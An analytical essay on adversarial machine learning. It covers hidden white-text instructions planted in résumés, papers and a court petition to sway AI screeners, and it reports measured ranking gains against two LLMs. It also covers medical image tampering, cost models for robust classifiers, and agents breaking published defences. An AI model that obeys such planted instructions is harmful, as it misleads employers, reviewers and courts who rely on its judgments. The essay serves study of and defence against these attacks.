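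Other counts vary widely. The Star (2025) reports that ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or 10% of those it scans with AI. According to Entrepreneur, the hiring platform Greenhouse found white text in 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025. The Independent reports that the rates were higher for jobs in technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity. But in Greenhouse's own survey of 1,200 American job seekers, 41% admitted to using hidden text and 52% of the rest were considering it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey*.

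The 41% and the 1% can both be right, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of documents. If everyone who admitted to the trick had used it in one of every 40 applications, about 1% of applications would contain it. Some people may also have misunderstood the question, and some hidden text may have escaped detection. ManpowerGroup's higher figure could include text that nobody hid on purpose, such as remnants of a template.

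#### Finding the text

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now uses both. The first looks for text that is smaller than 4 points, leaves almost no ink on the page, or is too close in colour to the background. It measures colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and flags any text less than 15 units from the background. On a white background, (255, 255, 255), text at (250, 250, 250) is √(5² + 5² + 5²) = 8.7 units away, so the detector flags it. A language model then decides whether the passage looks like manipulation or an accident.

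The second detector converts each page to an image and uses a model that can read images to find extracted text that does not appear in the image. This can catch methods of hiding text that nobody has written a rule for. General-purpose prompt injection detectors did worse than either detector because a résumé contains so much ordinary text around the hidden passage.

Hidden keywords in a résumé are a sign that the applicant is being deceptive, just as a message to AI scanners is a sign that a file is malware. An applicant who knows Excel can say so in visible text without risk. Hidden keywords are mainly useful for claims that the applicant wants the software to read but hopes the recruiter, who might ask about them, won't see.

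#### How much it helps

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for a job in IT support. They added one of two sentences to a résumé. The first praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, and the second told the model to rate the candidate above all others whatever the résumé said. When all ten were equally qualified and only one résumé had the extra sentence, it moved up the ranking this often:

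| Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 86.2% (4.2 places on average) | 7.4% (0.6 places) |
| Instruction | 85.4% (4.1 places) | 59.7% (2.4 places) |

In a group of ten equally qualified applicants, the average starting position is 5.5, so a gain of 4.1 places puts the résumé between first and second. Baxi and colleagues then tested a pool in which half the applicants had ten years of experience and half had five. If the model ranks by experience, the weaker five start in eighth place on average. With DeepSeek, the instruction moved a weaker applicant up 6.5 places, again to between first and second. The researchers conclude that the trick is less effective on average when applicants differ in quality, but with this model it could make up for a five-year gap in experience.

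With DeepSeek, the advantage shrank steadily as more résumés contained the sentence, and almost vanished once 80% did, because only one applicant can be first. Malware authors don't have this problem, because one file that gets past a detector does not displace another. At the rates Greenhouse and hireEZ report, few of an applicant's rivals use the trick.

These results are for two inexpensive models, and newer ones may behave differently. A higher rank also doesn't guarantee an interview. *ResumeShield* (2026) introduces a benchmark that counts an attack as successful only if the screening decision changes. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* say that such tricks do not influence hiring software. However, an executive at ManpowerGroup said in a Fortune report (2024) that hidden keywords do work, but might account for only 10% or 15%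 of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one.

Hidden text is free to add, so whether it helps an applicant depends on the risk of detection. Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance of an interview and hidden text would raise it to 8%, but the employer rejects anyone it catches. Hidden text improves the applicant's chances if the probability of detection is below 37.5%, since 0.625 × 8% = 5%. For a strong applicant whose chance would rise from 40% to 43%, it helps only if the probability of detection is below 7%. Weak applicants therefore have the most reason to try it, so hidden text is some evidence that an applicant is weak.

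### Hidden instructions to reviewers and judges

In 2025, some researchers used the same trick to influence peer review, hiding instructions in their manuscripts. Some of the reviewers whom journals and conferences ask to judge a paper give the file to a language model, and a hidden request for a favourable review can then influence the verdict. Zhang and colleagues mention the episode as one of a few isolated reports, which give little indication of how common the practice is.

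An instruction hidden in a paper in white text can only affect reviewers who use a model to read it. Suppose one reviewer in five relies on a model and the instruction works half the time. It would then affect 10% of reviews, and a paper with three reviewers would have a 27% chance of at least one affected review. An author has much more to lose than a job applicant, because a résumé usually goes to one employer, while a published paper carries its authors' names and any reader can find the white text by selecting the page. If the instruction raises the chance of acceptance by three percentage points, and exposure would do as much harm as ten acceptances do good, the trick is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 0.3%.

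Lawyers face a similar risk. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes a case in Brazil in which two lawyers hid instructions in white text in a petition. The instructions were for the court's AI systems to review the petition without challenging it, regardless of any other instructions they had. The court found the text and fined both lawyers. It already knew who they were and could punish them directly.

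### Altered images and medical bills

In March 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues from Harvard and MIT warned in *Science* about adversarial attacks on medical machine learning. American doctors and hospitals earn more when insurers approve more claims. If an insurer let a model decide from a scan or photograph whether a treatment was necessary, a dishonest clinic would have a financial reason to alter the image. Finlayson's team suggested storing a hash of each image, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters a pixel. They also advised against demanding robust models too early, because that might hold back useful technology.

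A clinic does have a motive to fool an insurer's model, but it has easier ways to get a false claim paid. Suppose an insurer pays $2,000 to remove a mole if its model classifies the photograph as cancerous. Developing a perturbation that fools the model costs $50,000 and works 90% of the time. Entering a false diagnosis or a different billing code (the short code that identifies the treatment) costs nothing and works 60% of the time. The perturbation earns an extra 0.3 × $2,000 = $600 per claim on average, so the clinic would have to file 84 false claims to recover the $50,000.

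An altered image is harder to explain than a false billing code, which can pass for a clerical error. An audit would also expose the fraud, because a doctor who looked at the picture would still see a harmless mole. A clinic could instead submit a photograph of another patient's cancer. The model would classify it correctly, an auditor would agree, and the file's hash would match. Altering the image makes sense only if the insurer's model ignores the rest of the claim and nobody checks the pictures afterwards.

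The software developer Tom Slee objected to the paper for a different reason. *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) is mainly about what Slee calls workarounds, in which people alter an input to correct a model's mistake. For instance, welfare caseworkers in Ontario learned to enter clients' details so that an automated system's decisions fit the caseworkers' view of the clients' needs and the law. A doctor might do the same for a patient whose treatment a model has wrongly refused. This would not be an adversarial example as defined here, because the model was wrong about the original input.

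A doctor's workaround for a wrongful refusal can look identical to fraud. Finlayson and colleagues point out that doctors often cannot say for certain whether a mole in a photograph is cancerous, so there may be no correct label to compare with the model's output. A check that blocks every alteration will block both workarounds and fraud. Suppose it prevents 20 false claims of $2,000 each but also stops doctors from correcting ten wrongful refusals. The insurer saves $40,000 on the false claims, and ten patients go without treatment unless they appeal.

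Slee argues that treating doctors as the likely attackers means taking the insurer's side, since insurers also have a motive to manipulate the system. Slee quotes an article on a survey of American doctors. The article repeats a suggestion that some insurers routinely refuse treatments they are supposed to cover and approve them on appeal, knowing that many doctors have no time to appeal. If an appeal takes $100 worth of a doctor's time and the claim is worth $80, the doctor will not appeal, and the insurer keeps the money. Changing a code on the form takes a minute, so a doctor with a valid claim may be as tempted to do it as one with a false claim.

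## When a defender should pay for a more robust model

A robust model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs than the model it replaces, and the great majority of inputs are unaltered. Whether the protection is worth these extra mistakes depends mainly on how common attacks are and how much damage each one does.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary model labels 99.5% correctly. When an attacker can change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, the robust model is right 75.28% of the time.

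### How much accuracy to give up

Raff, Benaroch and Farris offer a simple test in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs 1 and a successful attack costs c. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as about anything else. The average cost per input is then

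ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + cp

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cp(1 − A + z).

The two are equal when

z = cpA / ((1 − p) + cp),

and the robust model is the better choice if it loses less accuracy than this. If a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake, c is 1 and the limit is simply pA. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the limit is 0.95 points, so a robust replacement must be at least 94.05% accurate. The average losses that Bunzel found are several times larger.

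On this basis, Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build a robust model. They accept that c can be much higher than 1, for instance when a fraudster has moved the loaned money abroad, but they do not work out how much this matters. The table shows the lowest acceptable accuracy for a robust model that replaces one with 95% accuracy.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
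|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.05% | 86.28% | 47.26% |
| 0.1% | 94.91% | 94.06% | 86.36% |
| 0.01% | 94.99% | 94.91% | 94.06% |

A robust model can cost a defender less overall even if it makes more ordinary mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, an ordinary mistake costs $1, and a missed attack costs $100 (c = 100). An ordinary model with 95% accuracy on the 9,900 ordinary inputs makes 495 mistakes there and misses all 100 attacks, for a total of $10,495. A robust model with 90% accuracy makes 990 ordinary mistakes and misses ten attacks, for a total of $1,990. If a missed attack cost only $1, the totals would be $595 and $1,000, and the ordinary model would cost less.

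The savings from a robust model must also cover its extra training cost. Raff and colleagues estimate that training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Their equation for the number of inputs needed to break even has a sign error, but that number can be calculated directly from the costs above. In the $1,990 example, the robust model saves about 85 cents per input, so it would recover an extra $1 million after 1.2 million inputs. If c were 1 and the robust model were 94.5% accurate, it would save less than half a cent per input and need about 222 million inputs.

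### Robust models still make mistakes under attack

Attackers fool robust models more often than this test assumes. Samsinger and colleagues use measured rates instead. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the ordinary and robust models on unaltered inputs, and r₁ and r₂ are their accuracies under attack, the robust model is better when the share of attacks exceeds

p = (a₁ − a₂) / ((a₁ − a₂) + (r₂ − r₁)).

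Samsinger and colleagues' main example uses results from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Adversarial training lowered a model's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%. Samsinger and colleagues say the two models are equally accurate overall when about 17% of inputs are attacks, although these figures give 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3) = 15.7%. The test proposed by Raff and colleagues gives only 8.3%, because it ignores the attacks that still work against the more robust model.

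Robust models have improved since then. With Bunzel's figures, and if every attack fools the ordinary model, the crossover falls to 7.3%, still far above the 1% of inputs that Samsinger and colleagues think an attacker might realistically control. But they assume that all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does c times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the defender must multiply r₂ − r₁ by c. At c = 100, the newer model is worth using once one input in about 1,300 is an attack.

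### Attackers respond to the defence

Both formulas take the share of attacks as given. In the full game that Samsinger and colleagues analyse, the attacker chooses that share. The attacker attacks as often as possible if the success rate is above the break-even rate, and not at all if it is below.

The interesting case is an attack that is profitable against the ordinary model but not against the robust one. With the 2017 models, attacks succeed 96.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the robust one. Suppose the attacker needs a 60% success rate to break even. If the defender always uses the ordinary model, the attacker attacks at every opportunity. If the defender switches to the robust model, the attacks stop, but the defender is then using a less accurate model to prevent attacks that are no longer happening, and they would resume if the defender switched back.

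The game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. The defender picks a model at random for each input, using the ordinary one 13.7% of the time, which brings the attacker's average success rate to exactly 60%. Attacks make up 15.7% of inputs, so the defender does equally well with either model. This equilibrium requires an attacker who controls more than 15.7% of the inputs.

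Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real opponents would settle into this balance, because a small change by either side upsets it. They expect the break-even rate to be close to zero, so attackers would use every input they control. They advise "Do not defend your classifier" if the share of inputs that attackers control is at or below the crossover. At 1% and equal costs, they reach the same conclusion as Raff and colleagues, even though they expect constant attacks.

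The game does show a problem with using today's share of attacks in the formula. Suppose a company's ordinary model is 95% accurate, attacks make up 0.1% of inputs, each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, and a robust model would lose two points of accuracy. The largest loss worth accepting is 0.94 points, so the company keeps its ordinary model. Then somebody publishes a tool that makes the attack profitable, and the share rises to 1%. The limit is now 8.7 points, so the company should switch. If the switch drives the attackers away, the share will fall, and applying the formula again would lead the company to switch back.

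The company should therefore use the share of attacks that the ordinary model would attract, but it cannot observe that share while it uses the robust one. Raff and colleagues partly concede this. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their conventional security, and they recommend including robustness in long-term plans.

AI may speed this up by lowering attackers' start-up costs. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for published defences of image models and asked them to produce pictures that broke the defences. In the final version, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the defences that used real research code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. Today's models are much stronger and can probably break more. Cheaper expertise makes attacks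 more common, but it also reduces the value of a defence, because the models attacked here were already defended.

### Cheaper measures

Raff and colleagues would rather change the system around the model. The table shows how several such measures would affect the hypothetical fraudster's elaborate method, using the same figures as before: $60,000 to develop, a 20% success rate, $200 per success, a $10 account per failure and $2 per attempt.

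| Measure | What changes for the fraudster | Profit per attempt | Attempts needed to recover $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $30 | 2,000 |
| Limits on queries | Success rate falls to 6.7% | $2 | 30,000 |
| Barrier to access | A lost account costs $60 | −$10 | Never recovered |
| Retraining every quarter | The method lasts for 900 attempts | $30 | 2,000 |
| Random audit of 1% of payments | Success rate falls to 19.8% | $29.58 | 2,029 |
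| Human rule capping payments at $100 | A success brings in $100 | $10 | 6,000 |

Limiting queries forces the attacker to rely on a surrogate model. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge, and the table assumes a similar drop. Hiding the model's scores also helps the defender. Outsiders copied Proofpoint's spam filter with the help of metadata that the product added to emails, then used the copy to find messages that would get past the original.

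A barrier to access, such as requiring a credit card to open an account, raises the cost of failure, even for attackers who use no perturbation. If each lost account cost $60, the fraudster's plain method, which succeeds 8% of the time, would lose an average of $41.20 per attempt. A robust model doesn't stop attackers who rely on the model's ordinary mistakes, and may even help them by making more of those mistakes.

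Retraining limits how long a method keeps working. At ten attempts a day, the fraudster would earn $27,000 in a 90-day quarter and never recover the development cost, unless a cheap repair got the tool working again.

Random audits barely affect the fraudster's profit, but they let the company estimate p. Suppose a robust model would lower accuracy from 95% to 90%. If c is 1, the model is worthwhile only if attacks exceed 5.3% of inputs, and the company could rule that out with 95% confidence if about 55 random checks found none. If c is 100, the threshold falls to 0.056%, and the company would need about 5,400 checks with no attacks found. The auditors must also be able to recognise an attack, and the result applies only to the period they checked.

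Raff and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures have drawbacks. A rule that wrongly blocks 2% of honest payments does about as much harm as a model that is two percentage points less accurate, so a company should weigh both harms in the same way.

A robust model can also fail because the attacker can evade it with a cheap change. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) examines how much a phisher must spend to get a detected page past a classifier. If half the pages need only one change of the cheapest kind, the median cost of evasion cannot exceed the cost of that change, whatever model the defender uses. In the paper's tests, many pages were this easy to disguise under every model design. Removing the feature that the change alters from the model, or making it more expensive to fake, would help more than changing the design.

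### Which attacks are realistic

Raff and colleagues also rate the threats to an average company by what the attacker wants and knows. A grey-box attacker knows some but not all details of the model. Inversion means extracting information about the model or its training data.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
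| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

Raff and colleagues regard a robust model as an important defence only against "realistic" attacks. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent, and "impractical" ones require information that costs too much to get. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but existing techniques can largely prevent them. For example, adding carefully measured randomness to a model's answers can hide details of individual training records.

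The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They are less dismissive than the paper's title, since evasion is rated realistic for any attacker without full knowledge. The white-box column is the most doubtful because it depends on almost nobody obtaining the model, and outsiders have obtained Cylance's model and Gmail's file-type model.

Raff and colleagues make an exception for software that customers install themselves. They reviewed eight well-known cases and concluded that robust methods were among the few workable remedies for Cylance, because antivirus companies sell to home users and anyone can buy a copy to study. They also see a need for robust models after a break-in exposes a company's model or data. In one of the eight cases, a misconfigured web service left a face recognition company's code and training data open to anyone.

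The paper's other exceptions are governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products. Attackers who target these organisations have large budgets or stand to gain unusually large rewards. The list is long for a paper that advises most companies against robust models, and it includes several of the businesses that criminals most want to deceive.

### Assuming a capable attacker

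Many security researchers would begin with what an attacker could do, rather than with the attacks a company has seen. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues tell anyone who proposes a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works and will design an attack against it. This follows a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military codes in 1883. Carlini and colleagues also argue that random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker can search for one deliberately.

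The 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10 show why the assumption matters. One model, trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, was right 95.1% of the time against single-step attacks. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% against an attack that took many small steps, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary model. A company that tested only the single-step attack would calculate a crossover of 7.3%. But the defence would not be worth having against the many-step attack, however common attacks were, because it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 4.9 points.

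This advice is compatible with the cost models because it concerns how to measure r₂, the robust model's accuracy under attack, not how often attacks occur. A company can measure r₂ against the best attack available and still decide that attacks are too rare to justify the expense. Attackers are always present in cybersecurity, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends both provably robust models and safeguards that do not use machine learning, since no model will be foolproof.

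The main disagreement is over secrecy. In the experiments in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a rational defender hides as much of the system as possible, because attackers who know less succeed less often. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts secrecy as one measure among many but warns against making it the main protection. If the secret gets out, a company that relied on it may face white-box attacks with no other defence ready.

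Carlini, Athalye and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out through queries. Gmail's secret key is fairly easy to replace, since retraining the model with a new key would cost Google about $165 at the computing price assumed earlier. An antivirus product that runs entirely on customers' computers cannot rely on such a key, because every customer would receive it along with the model.
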